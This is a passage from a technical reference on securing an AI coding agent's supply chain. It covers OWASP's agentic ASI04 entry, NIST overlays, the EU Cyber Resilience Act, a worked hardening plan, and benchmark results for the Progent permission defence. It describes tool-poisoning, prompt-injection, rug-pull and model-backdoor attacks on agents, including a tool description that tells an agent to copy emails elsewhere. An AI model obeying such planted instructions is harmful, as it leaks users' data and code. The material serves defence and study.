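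In SAMM, the two streams of a practice cover separate subjects, so Software Dependencies has its own score. SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI* reports that AIMA instead uses the same two streams for every practice, "Create & Promote" and "Measure & Improve". The first covers putting practices in place and the second covers monitoring and refining them, as Cyber Compliance Watch's *OWASP AIMA* explains. On this account, a company's work on dependencies would be part of a broader score.

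None of AIMA's eight domains is dedicated to suppliers. The closest are Implementation, which includes secure builds, and Data Management, which includes training data. Neither SecurityCareers.help nor Tripwire describes any questions about third-party models, tools or skills. A company that wants to use AIMA for its supply chain should first look for such questions in the worksheets, and add its own if it finds too few. It would also have to decide how much of the rest it needs, since AIMA covers fairness, ethics and privacy as well as security. Tripwire warns that organisations often underestimate the time and expertise this takes.

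AIMA's scoring can make gaps easier to find than SAMM's. According to SecurityCareers.help, an organisation reaches a level in an AIMA practice only if it answers yes to every question up to that level. Partial progress towards the next level earns a plus sign. If SAMM scored Secure Build this way, the company that had an excellent build process but did nothing about dependencies would not reach level 1, whereas SAMM's averages give it half the available points. However, under the stricter rule, a company that fails one minor question gets the same level as one that fails several important ones.

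Neither model is specifically for agents, but in June 2026 OWASP's GenAI Security Project introduced a maturity framework for agentic AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes it as a practical decision tool for organisations whose use of agents has outpaced their governance.

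## Guidance written for agents: OWASP's agentic list, NIST's overlays and binding law

Neither SP 800-218A nor SAMM mentions MCP servers or skills, so the company with the coding assistant has had to work out for itself how to apply the two documents to them. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a list of the ten most critical security risks for agents, written with more than 100 experts. The fourth entry, ASI04, covers the supply chain.

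### ASI04: definition, attacks and examples

*Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten* (Cox, 2026) quotes OWASP's definition of agentic supply chain risk, which arises when third parties provide agents, tools or related parts that may be malicious, compromised or altered in transit. These parts include model weights, plug-ins, datasets, registries, update channels, other agents, and interfaces such as MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different makers pass work to each other.

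*OWASP ASI04*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, describes several attack patterns. An attacker may hide instructions in a prompt template that an agent loads from an outside source, in a tool description, or in an agent card, the file in which an A2A agent describes itself. The attacker may also register a name that resembles a trusted service's, or compromise a registry.

According to Zealynx's *OWASP ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain*, OWASP's worked example is postmark-mcp, which fits the definition well. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who led the project, gave the GitHub MCP exploit as another example when they launched the list. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack usually known by that name, in which the malicious instructions were in an issue that a stranger could post on a public repository. GitHub's server was genuine and unaltered, so the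 case seems closer to ASI01, the entry on hijacking an agent's goals.

OWASP also lists an attack on Amazon Q, a coding assistant, under tool misuse, although the attack fits OWASP's own definition of a supply chain compromise. Snyk's *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities* explains that someone had inserted harmful instructions for the agent into Amazon's own extension for a code editor. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) found scenarios involving packages in all ten entries of OWASP's list, so a company that reads only ASI04, the supply chain entry, will miss some of them.

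### What it adds to the list for language models

OWASP's older list, for applications built on language models, already had a supply chain entry. Cox quotes OWASP's explanation that the 2025 version of that entry focused on static dependencies. The 2026 edition covers third-party models, training data, adapters and model files, according to an SC Media article produced in partnership with the OWASP project. That would include the company's open-weight model and its adapter. ASI04 adds the parts that an agent finds or reloads while it runs, including other agents. OWASP (2026) maps the two lists to each other.

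Snyk illustrates the difference with an invented finance company. A developer finds an email tool through an internal registry, and the team connects it to the company's agent. The agent reads the tool's description, which contains an instruction to copy every message to an extra address. The registry stores the tool as an approved connector, so two more agents start using it and leak data too. The company with the coding assistant could have the same problem if it kept approved MCP servers in a central repository, as SAMM recommends. A bad version that got through review would reach every laptop as an approved server, though the company could withdraw it from one place.

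### The nine recommended measures

Velida's *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* quotes the nine measures in ASI04 and describes how he applied them to Biotrackr, his agent for looking up health data.

| Measure | What OWASP recommends |
|---|---|
| 1. Provenance and bills of materials | Sign prompts and tool definitions, keep an inventory with SBOMs and AIBOMs, and use curated registries |
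| 2. Dependency gatekeeping | Allow only approved, pinned parts, look for typosquats, and reject anything unsigned or unverified |
| 3. Containment and builds | Run sensitive agents in isolation with strict network or system limits, and require builds that others can reproduce exactly |
| 4. Prompts and memory | Keep prompts, orchestration scripts and the structure of the agent's memory under version control, with peer review |
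| 5. Security between agents | Make agents prove their identity to each other, sign their messages, and forbid open registration |
| 6. Continuous validation | Recheck hashes, signatures and bills of materials while the agent runs, and watch for unusual behaviour |
| 7. Pinning beyond packages | Pin prompts, tools and settings by hash, release changes in stages, and roll back if a hash or the behaviour changes unexpectedly |
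| 8. Kill switch | Be able to disable a tool, prompt or agent connection everywhere at once |
| 9. Zero-trust design | Design the system on the assumption that the model or another component will fail or be exploited |

Several of these measures give text the same protection as code. Biotrackr, for example, loads its system prompt from a cloud configuration store. Changes to the prompt normally go through code review, but someone with access to the store could edit it directly. The agent would use the new prompt after its next restart, and the code history would not show why its behavior had changed. Measures 6 and 7 would expose the edit by comparing the prompt's hash with the approved one, but Velida has not yet set up this comparison.

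A kill switch would have been useful after the attack on skills.sh, because removing the malicious skills from the registry did not remove installed copies. Velida can cut Biotrackr off from its health data within minutes by revoking a key, but he has no switch for disabling individual tools. A company that can only turn off its whole assistant may hesitate until it is sure the warning is genuine.

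Discussing similar advice from Anthropic, Cox argues that approved tool lists, limited permissions and human review are either impossible at scale or leave an agent with so little freedom that it becomes ordinary software. Such limits do conflict with the purpose of an agent meant to discover new tools. But Cox overstates the problem for the coding assistant, which could have a fixed set of servers and skills and still decide which files to read and how to fix a failing test. Biotrackr has 12 tools, all fixed in its code.

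### Why nobody can pass or fail ASI04

ASI04 has no maturity levels, required evidence or pass mark. OWASP (2025) describes the whole list as "risks and mitigations", and Sotiropoulos and colleagues call it a shared language. A company can use it to decide what to discuss with a supplier, but not to certify the supplier's answers.

Velida's assessment shows how much this leaves to judgement. He counts five measures as fully implemented and four as partial. He names gaps in measures 1, 6, 7 and 8, so he must count security between agents as fully implemented, although Biotrackr has only one agent. He must also count measure 3 as fully implemented, yet he recommends adding the project setting that creates a lockfile. Another assessor could reasonably give Biotrackr a lower score, and ASI04 has no criteria to settle the disagreement.

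In September 2026, OWASP announced a separate Agent Control Standard. Until a supplier can cite a standard with testable requirements, its claim to follow ASI04 is of little use without details of each measure.

### AI bills of materials

An ordinary SBOM could list the company's adapter as a file with a name, version and hash. An AIBOM can also record how the adapter was made and what it is for.

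| Information | Possible entry for the adapter | How the company could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version, author and hash | Find affected laptops after a warning |
| Origin | The base model and its version | Check whether a problem in the base model matters |
| Training | The datasets and the training method | Trace a dataset that turns out to contain poisoned examples |
| Purpose and limits | Supported programming languages and known weaknesses | Decide whether the adapter suits the task |
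| Test results | Scores on named tests | Compare them with the company's own results |

Two machine-readable formats can hold this information. CycloneDX, an OWASP project, added support for machine learning models in version 1.5 in 2023. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024. CycloneDX can also list remote services, so the company could record the issue tracker's MCP server with its provider and address. Velida recommends also including prompt templates, tool registrations and guardrail settings.

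OWASP's AIBOM Generator automates part of the work for models on Hugging Face. It collects information from a model's repository and model card (the publisher's description of the model), then produces a CycloneDX file and a completeness score. The score measures how much the publisher has documented, not whether the information is true. The fake Privacy Filter repository contained malware, but such a tool could still have produced a credible-looking bill of materials from its copied description.

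Even an accurate list describes the agent only as it was when the list was made. Suppose the company produces an AIBOM for the coding assistant on Monday. On Tuesday, a local MCP server fetches its newest version at startup, the issue tracker's vendor rewrites a tool description, and the assistant installs a package to make a test pass. The AIBOM is now out of date in three places, although the company has not released a new version of the assistant.

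The company could narrow the gap by having the agent framework add an entry whenever it loads a server, skill or package. This would help investigators after an attack, and checking each new entry against the approved list could also stop some attacks. But a list of components doesn't cover everything an attacker can use. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) points out that attackers can influence an agent through its data sources and memory without touching its infrastructure or weights. The company could log every web page the agent reads, but few people would consider that log a list of components.

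The problem is much smaller for an agent like Biotrackr, whose tools change only when Velida releases new code. A build-time list would omit little apart from the system prompt in the configuration store.

### OWASP's advice on third-party MCP servers

OWASP's *CheatSheet* (2025) is a guide for organisations that use third-party MCP servers. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* summarises its advice as understanding what privileges a server has, restricting and validating its behaviour, and monitoring it while it runs.

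The guide covers prompt injection, tool poisoning (malicious instructions in a tool's description) and memory poisoning (false information or instructions that stay in the agent's memory and affect later tasks). It also covers interference between tools, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, where one server's descriptions changed how the agent used another server.

OWASP's defences start with finding a server and verifying who runs it. OWASP then recommends that the company control who can connect to the server, give it as little access as possible, and approve it through a formal process. It also recommends that people oversee what the agent does with the server, and that the company sandbox the client, which is the part of the agent that connects to servers. If the company also ran its local server in that sandbox, with access only to the project folder, a malicious update could not read the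 developer's other files. It could still misuse anything in the project folder, just as postmark-mcp misused emails it needed in order to work.

Vetting the publisher is not enough either, because attackers can compromise a server's libraries, plug-ins or build pipeline. OWASP covers these attacks in *MCP04:2025*, an entry in a separate list of MCP risks. They are another reason to include exact dependencies in each approval, as Kan and colleagues recommend.

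OWASP also released a guide for MCP server developers in February 2026. According to Cyber Compliance Watch's *OWASP MCP Server*, the guide advises them to treat a server as a high-risk place to run code and to keep each user's session in its own container. It prohibits token passthrough, in which a server receives an access token from the agent and forwards it to another service. It also recommends cryptographic signing to guard against rug pulls, in which a tool changes after the user has approved it.

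A user cannot carry out these measures on someone else's remote server but can ask about them. For example, the company could ask the issue tracker's vendor whether its server keeps customers' sessions apart and what it does with their tokens.

### NIST's control overlays

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers can choose controls, modify them, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves open.

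The control CM-14, for example, requires certain components to have an approved digital signature before they can be installed, but each organisation decides which components. An overlay for agents could specify MCP servers, skills and model weights. Two agencies that followed it would then check signatures on the same kinds of components, which neither ASI04 nor SP 800-218A can ensure.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes overlays for five uses:

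- adapting and using generative systems, such as an assistant based on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive systems, which forecast or classify
- using a single agent
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for developers

The coding assistant would fall under the single-agent overlay. If the company let it hand work to other agents, the multi-agent overlay would be more relevant. The overlay for developers would link the controls to the practices in SP 800-218A, so a supplier could show how its development work meets controls that a federal customer already uses.

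None of the five overlays is ready. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026, and the project page has no other drafts. The outline would cover a model that screens loan applications but not an agent that installs packages. For now, a company that wants to use SP 800-53 for agents has to choose the controls and fill in the open values itself.

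On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). It did so under an executive order of 29 September that requires agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Existing publications keep their old wording, so people looking for the overlays may need to search for both names. Despite the new name, the proposed overlays still cover ordinary assistants and predictive models.

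### What the cyber security agencies say about suppliers

On 1 May 2026, CISA, the NSA and other agencies published the joint guidance that contained the procurement-agent example. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as the five countries' first joint guidance specifically on agentic AI.

The NSA describes five groups of recommended practices, which cover designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and managing third-party components. S2i2's *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own* reports that the agencies list unvetted third-party components among the design and configuration risks. The same group includes weak separation between agent environments and cached authorisation decisions, where a system keeps using an old permission check.

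These weaknesses can make a bad component harder to contain. If a company discovers that an MCP server is malicious and withdraws its access, but the assistant checks permissions only when it starts, the server may keep its access until each developer restarts the assistant. A kill switch would have to clear the permissions stored in each running assistant as well as change the central list. Suppliers don't have to follow this guidance unless a contract or law requires it.

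### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, is binding. It applies to "products with digital elements", which include most software that businesses supply in the EU if it can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers have the main duties, and the Act's obligations take effect in stages.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
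| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties apply, including those on components and SBOMs |

The reporting duty covers products already on the market. The other duties apply to older products only if their makers substantially modify them after 11 December 2027.

Article 13 requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence on third-party components, including free open-source ones. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must report it to the maintainer and address it in their own product. The Act's introduction suggests checks such as reviewing a component's security update history, searching vulnerability databases and running further security tests. On 17 September 2025, postmark-mcp would probably have passed the database search because nobody had reported it. Only a test of the new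 version's behaviour was likely to reveal the extra recipient.

Manufacturers also have to produce an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, but it only has to cover top-level dependencies. Many programs install LiteLLM as a dependency of another package, so an SBOM that meets this minimum could omit it. CISA's stricter minimum includes the dependencies of dependencies. The EU Act does not require manufacturers to publish the SBOM, although authorities can request it. A customer that wants a copy should require one in the contract.

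Under Article 14, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe incidents, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

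The Act's introduction gives malicious code in a manufacturer's release channel as an example of a severe incident, which is close to what happened to LiteLLM and TanStack. PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM releases in under three hours, so a report made at the 24-hour deadline would have been too late to prevent the downloads. It could still have helped people who had installed the malware and needed to replace their credentials.

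The requirement that products install security updates automatically by default, where appropriate, could conflict with a waiting period for new versions. But users must be able to opt out or postpone an update, so a company could still wait three days if it was willing to leave a known flaw unpatched meanwhile.

Whether the Act applies depends on how the agent is supplied. A business that sells a coding assistant for customers to install on their laptops is a manufacturer. The company in the running example built its assistant for its own staff and does not supply it to anyone else, so it probably has no manufacturer's duties. A remote MCP server offered only as an online service is generally outside the Act, but it is covered if it is part of a product that needs it for one of its functions and the product's manufacturer designed the server or had it designed.

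The Act defines software as computer code, which makes its treatment of weights and skills less clear. A skill's bundled script is code, but its written instructions and a file of weights may not be. A manufacturer that ships them inside an assistant still has to assess the security risks of the whole product, so it would be unwise to leave them out of its checks.

The Act does not cover volunteers who publish free software without commercial activity, and hosting software on an open registry does not by itself make the registry a supplier. The unpaid author of a local MCP server therefore has no duty to produce an SBOM or report an attack. A business that includes the server in an assistant it sells takes on those duties for its product, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

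## The practices applied to one coding agent

Suppose the company is preparing a release of its coding assistant that updates the local MCP server and replaces the release-notes skill with a better one by another author. The release goes through six steps, each producing a record or rule that the company can use later. All names, versions and values in the examples are invented.

### Listing the parts

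The company starts with an inventory entry for every part, including those that aren't changing. The entry for the local MCP server could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | project-tools, a local MCP server |
| Version | 2.5.0, replacing 2.4.3 |
| Source | npm, published by one volunteer |
| Hashes | In the lockfile, with those of 41 dependencies |
| Loads | When the assistant starts |
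| Can reach | A copy of the current project and the test runner |
| Credentials | None |
| Installed on | 60 developers' laptops |
| Person responsible | Head of developer tools |
| Last review | Version 2.4.3, in August |

SAMM's Software Dependencies stream calls for a list like this at level 1, and NIST's PS.3.2 calls for provenance data on every component of a release. In a note under PS.3.1, Booth and colleagues mention that an organisation may need to include models and their components in its asset inventory. Neither framework calls for a record of what each part can reach or which credentials it holds, but the company will need both facts if it has to withdraw the server quickly.

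The remote server's entry gives the hash as "unknown". The company should also compare the inventory with what is running on a few laptops.

### Deciding what may enter

The new skill needs approval before anyone installs it. The company's rule for skills could be:

> A skill may be added only after a named reviewer has read every file in its folder. It must not contain directions for the agent or the user to install a program or to follow instructions kept outside that folder.

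The second sentence would have kept out most of the malicious skills on ClawHub and the skill that AIR controlled through a web page. It would also reject some legitimate skills. If the new release-notes skill requires a program that converts documents, the company can review that program as a package, install it centrally and delete the requirement from its copy of the skill.

PW.4.4 and level 2 of Software Dependencies both call for a decision at this point, but neither provides wording for the rule. PO.4.1, a Medium-priority NIST task, is to define criteria for an organisation's security checks, and it suggests requiring a person's approval above a risk threshold. The company could require approval for any part that includes a script, needs a credential or opens a network connection. A text-only skill would fall below that threshold, so the rule for skills has to apply regardless of the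 threshold.

### Fixing the versions

The company pins the MCP server and its dependencies in a lockfile, and stores a hash of the skill's folder and a hash of each weights file. For the issue tracker's remote server, it can pin only the text that the server sends. The company's record for one tool could look like this:

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Server | Issue tracker (remote) |
| Tool | search_issues |
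| Text covered | The tool's name and description, and those of all its inputs |
| SHA-256 hash | 7c1e…b09a |
| Approved | 6 October 2026, by the head of developer tools |

SHA-256 is a standard method of calculating a hash. The hash covers the descriptions of the inputs because the model reads those too. The company should arrange the fields in the same order every time, because a different order would change the hash and cause a false alarm. A second hash, covering the complete tool list, would reveal an added tool.

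The check has to run whenever the server sends its tool list, because a description can change after installation, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. If a hash doesn't match, the framework should leave the tool out of the model's input until somebody has compared the old and new text. The company must also store the hashes somewhere the assistant cannot write to.

Level 3 of SAMM's Software Dependencies stream calls for exact versions, and NIST's PS.1.3 recommends measures such as hashes and signatures for model weights. Neither calls for a hash of a tool description, but OWASP's ASI04 does, in its measure on pinning prompts, tools and settings. That hash covers only the description's text, not the code behind the tool.

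### Limiting what each part can reach

A bad part may still get past all these checks, and the harm it can do depends on its access. *SilentCall*'s backdoor, for example, was useless without a tool call that could send credentials out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that controlling a model's actions is easier than searching its weights. Ordinary software can decide whether a particular action is permitted, but the search for hidden malicious behaviour in a model is open-ended.

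The company's permission list for the assistant could be:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read and edit files | Only in a copy of the current project |
| Run tests and other commands | Only in the isolated environment |
| Load the model's weights | Allowed, but without permission to change them |
| Search the issue tracker | Only the current project's issues |
| Push code | Only to a new branch of the current repository |
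| Install a package | Only from the company's store of approved packages |
| Merge code, or change the build workflow or editor settings | Ask a person |
| Publish a package, or read the developer's saved passwords and keys | Refuse |
| Connect to any other address | Refuse |

A program separate from the agent framework has to enforce this list, because a compromised version of the framework could skip its own checks.

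The assistant also needs its own credentials. A developer's personal token might give access to every repository in the company for months, whereas the assistant's token could cover one repository and expire after an hour. The early expiry helps if a thief saves the token for later but does little against a worm like Shai-Hulud, so the narrow scope matters more. The company could also keep the token outside the assistant's environment, in a small program that adds it to permitted requests. Malware inside the environment could not then steal the token, although it could still make permitted requests while it ran. Chu also recommends that an agent give up its permissions as soon as each subtask ends.

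The framework, the local MCP server and every command should run in an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine. A virtual machine isolates programs more strongly than a container because it has its own operating system. The environment holds a copy of the project, but not the developer's home folder, where keys and browser sessions are usually stored. The company deletes the environment after each task so that malware cannot remain there for the next one.

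Isolation has a weak point, because the assistant's work has to leave the environment. If the assistant pushed a branch with hidden editor settings, like those the Red Hat attackers planted, the settings could start a script when a developer opened the branch on a laptop. The permission list therefore requires a person to approve changes to editor settings. The company should enforce that rule when it receives the branch, because code inside the environment cannot interfere at that point.

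The environment should block outgoing connections by default and allow only the package store, the repository host and the issue tracker. An approved address can still be unsafe, because many customers share the same site. In the ContextCrush attack, the stolen files left through a GitHub issue that the attacker controlled. A filter that allowed all of GitHub would have let those files through, so the filter should also check the account and repository.

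Approval works only if people read what they approve, and Chu warns that human review gets worse as the volume rises. The list therefore requires approval in only a few cases. The approval prompt should show the exact lines of code that would change. The enforcing program should generate this display rather than the model, because a misled model could describe a harmful change as routine.

NIST's PO.5.1, on separating development environments, supports much of this and also recommends monitoring for passwords and keys stored as plain text. It would not cover an agent that is not involved in software development. The closest advice in the SAMM streams on suppliers and components is on compensating controls. ASI04 explicitly calls for isolation and strict network limits.

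### How well permission limits work

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much permission limits help when an attacker has misled the model. Their system, Progent, checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more about the task.

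An SMT solver, a conventional program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true together, then compares the old and new rules. If the new rules allow no tool call that the old ones refused, Progent applies them automatically. Any other change needs approval. A malicious bug report might lead the language model to propose wider permissions, but those permissions would take effect only if the approver accepted them.

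The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, messages, travel and office work while some of the data they read contains malicious instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the rules to imitate a careless user. When they kept the initial rules unchanged throughout a task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, but the researchers assumed that this reviewer had strong security awareness. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to read.

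On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. An inventory of approved tools would provide that information.

Shi and colleagues report that agents still completed nearly as many ordinary tasks, but later tests showed larger losses. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, on which every defence tested with GPT-4o sharply reduced the number of tasks completed. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) then tested Progent on both benchmarks against an attacker that revised its instructions after seeing which attempts worked. They used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, for the results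 below.

| Test of Progent | Successful attacks, without → with | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change reported | Shi and colleagues |
| AgentDojo, adapting attacker | 52.4% → 7.7% | 66.7% → 63.2% | Ma and colleagues |
| AgentDyn, adapting attacker | 59.1% → 12.7% | 46.7% → 6.7% | Ma and colleagues |
| GitHub tasks in AgentDyn, adapting attacker | 42.8% → 2.8% | 65% → 15% | Ma and colleagues |

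The GitHub tasks are the closest to a coding assistant's work. In these tasks, Progent stopped nearly all the attacks but also prevented most of the legitimate work, so a company that got this result would probably turn the limits off.

The wording of the request may explain much of the loss. If a developer asks the assistant to do whatever issue 412 says, the model that writes the rules does not yet have the information to identify which tools the task needs. Ma and colleagues found that for many such requests, Progent's rules allowed only tools that read data. Without a defence, the adapting attacker on AgentDojo succeeded in 79.2% of cases when the request left the action open, compared with 32.3% when it specified everything. Developers who name the change they want may therefore get more finished work and more protection.

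The policies can also affect the result. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that Progent's public release has no ready-made policies for AgentDyn's three agents, so the Agent-Sentry researchers wrote them by hand. A company would have to do the same for its own assistant and revise the policies whenever it added a tool.

Ma and several colleagues have also designed a competing defence, ROPE, which allows a sensitive value, such as a payment's recipient, only if it can trace the value to the user. In their tests on AgentDyn, agents with ROPE completed 43.3% of ordinary tasks and 2.9% of attacks succeeded. This suggests that strong limits need not prevent most of the work, but researchers with no stake in ROPE should repeat the test.

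*NOMOS* (2026), which presents another competitor to Progent, tested Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with an open-weight model. With Progent, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 62.5% of its tasks without an attack and 52.1% during one. With NOMOS, which turns a written policy into fixed rules before the agent starts, the agent completed 67.4% of its tasks under attack. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with Progent's original attack success rate of 1.0%, but a company should expect some attacks to succeed.

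None of these benchmarks fully represents a supply chain attack, because they mostly put malicious text in the data that uncompromised tools return. Checking the requests sent to a tool does not control malicious code inside the tool. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that when Progent runs as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, it cannot control tools built into the agent, which in a coding assistant often include the terminal. Even if Progent could control the terminal, a rule that let the assistant run tests would also let it run any code in the test files. For these cases, the company has to rely on isolation and network limits.

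*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent also does not address attacks on an agent's text output. An assistant could still tell a developer to paste a harmful command into a terminal outside the isolated environment, as many ClawHub skills did.

Newer models may need fewer added defences against malicious text. In Ma and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases, even with no defence added. But resistance to malicious instructions doesn't protect against a backdoor in the model itself.

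The company could start by giving the coding assistant a fixed permission list that no task-specific rule can override, which Progent also supports. Before the release, it should run the assistant on a sample of past tasks with and without the limits. If the limits stop too much useful work, the company can identify the rules responsible before developers begin asking for exceptions.

### Controlling updates

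The new version of the MCP server and all later versions follow one update rule:

No part of the agent updates automatically. The company holds each new version for three days unless it fixes a flaw that affects the company. A reviewer reads the changes, runs the version in isolation and approves its hash. The new version runs on five laptops for two days before the others receive it. A version that needs a new permission goes through admission again.

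Suppose the reviewer finds that version 2.5.0 sends crash reports to its author's website. The code may be harmless, but the reports could contain parts of the company's source code. The network limits would block the reports, so the company can approve the version and leave the new connection blocked, as long as the server works without it.

PW.4.4 recommends that organisations check components throughout their life cycles, and SAMM's Patching and Updating stream recommends a regular schedule. Neither includes a waiting period. In PW.8.2, Booth and colleagues recommend that organisations retest a model when someone retrains it or adds a data source. The company should also rerun its tests when it adds a skill or MCP server, because both give the model new text to follow.

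The rule cannot control the issue tracker's remote server. If the vendor rewrites its tool descriptions every week, developers will often lose the search tool for a few hours while someone reads the new text. The company may then decide that a local server is less trouble.

### Withdrawing a bad part

Before the release goes out, the company writes a withdrawal plan for each part. The plan for the new release-notes skill could be:

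1. The engineer on duty adds the skill's hash to a central block list. Every running assistant checks the list once a minute, unloads the skill and clears any permissions saved for it.
2. The engineer revokes every credential that the assistant could use while the skill was installed.
3. The head of developer tools finds the affected laptops in the inventory and saves their logs. The company then deletes the isolated environments and anything the assistant has stored in long-term memory since the skill arrived.
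4. Reviewers check every branch that the assistant has pushed since then, including its editor settings.
5. Developers write release notes by hand until the company approves another skill.

The engineer can take the first step on suspicion alone, because a false alarm means only a few hours without the skill. For the MCP server, the last step would be to restore the company's saved copy of version 2.4.3.

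NIST's RV.2.2 calls for such a plan, but its AI recommendations refer only to models. RV.3.3 recommends looking for similar flaws elsewhere, so reviewers here would check other skills by the same author and any that contain the same instruction. SAMM's Patching and Updating stream and ASI04's kill switch also cover parts of the plan. The company should rehearse the plan with a harmless skill and measure how long it takes for every laptop to unload it.

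### Five incidents and the steps that could have caught them

The table applies the six steps to five of the incidents and experiments. Its entries are this reference's own judgements, based on how each attack worked.

| Case | Earliest step that could have caught it | Does a framework ask for it? | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model, as in *SilentCall* | Limiting reach, by blocking the call that sends out credentials | Partly. PO.5.1 covers development environments | A subtle security flaw that the model writes into the product |
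| Compromised package, as with LiteLLM | Fixing versions, if the company had a lockfile before the attack | Yes. Software Dependencies, level 3 | Malware in the first version the company pins, or malware that stays inactive during the waiting period |
| postmark-mcp | Deciding what may enter, by asking Postmark whether it had published the package | Yes. PW.4.4 asks for a check of provenance | A genuine publisher who turns malicious and hides the change well |
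| ClawHub skills | Deciding what may enter, by refusing skills that require an outside program | Partly. PW.4.4 and Software Dependencies, level 2, cover third-party components but do not mention skills | Harmful text that a reviewer mistakes for a normal instruction |
| Skill that changed after review | Fixing versions if its files changed, as on skills.sh. Deciding what may enter if a linked page changed, as in AIR's test | Partly. Software Dependencies, level 3, could cover the files, but nothing covers the page | A harmful change to live information that the skill needs from outside |

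Some of these entries depend on favourable assumptions. A company that first installed LiteLLM on the morning of 24 March had no earlier version to keep, so it needed the waiting period, which neither NIST nor SAMM includes. In the postmark-mcp case, somebody had to think of contacting Postmark about a package whose publisher looked respectable. If nobody did, the next chance to catch the problem was the review of version 1.0.16.

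The poisoned model is the only case where limiting the agent's reach is the earliest step that helps, but doing so would have reduced the damage in other cases too. The LiteLLM malware would have found no cloud credentials or personal keys in the isolated environment, and the copied skills on skills.sh would have had no open route for sending data to the attackers. Limiting reach would have done little against most of the ClawHub skills and nothing against postmark-mcp.
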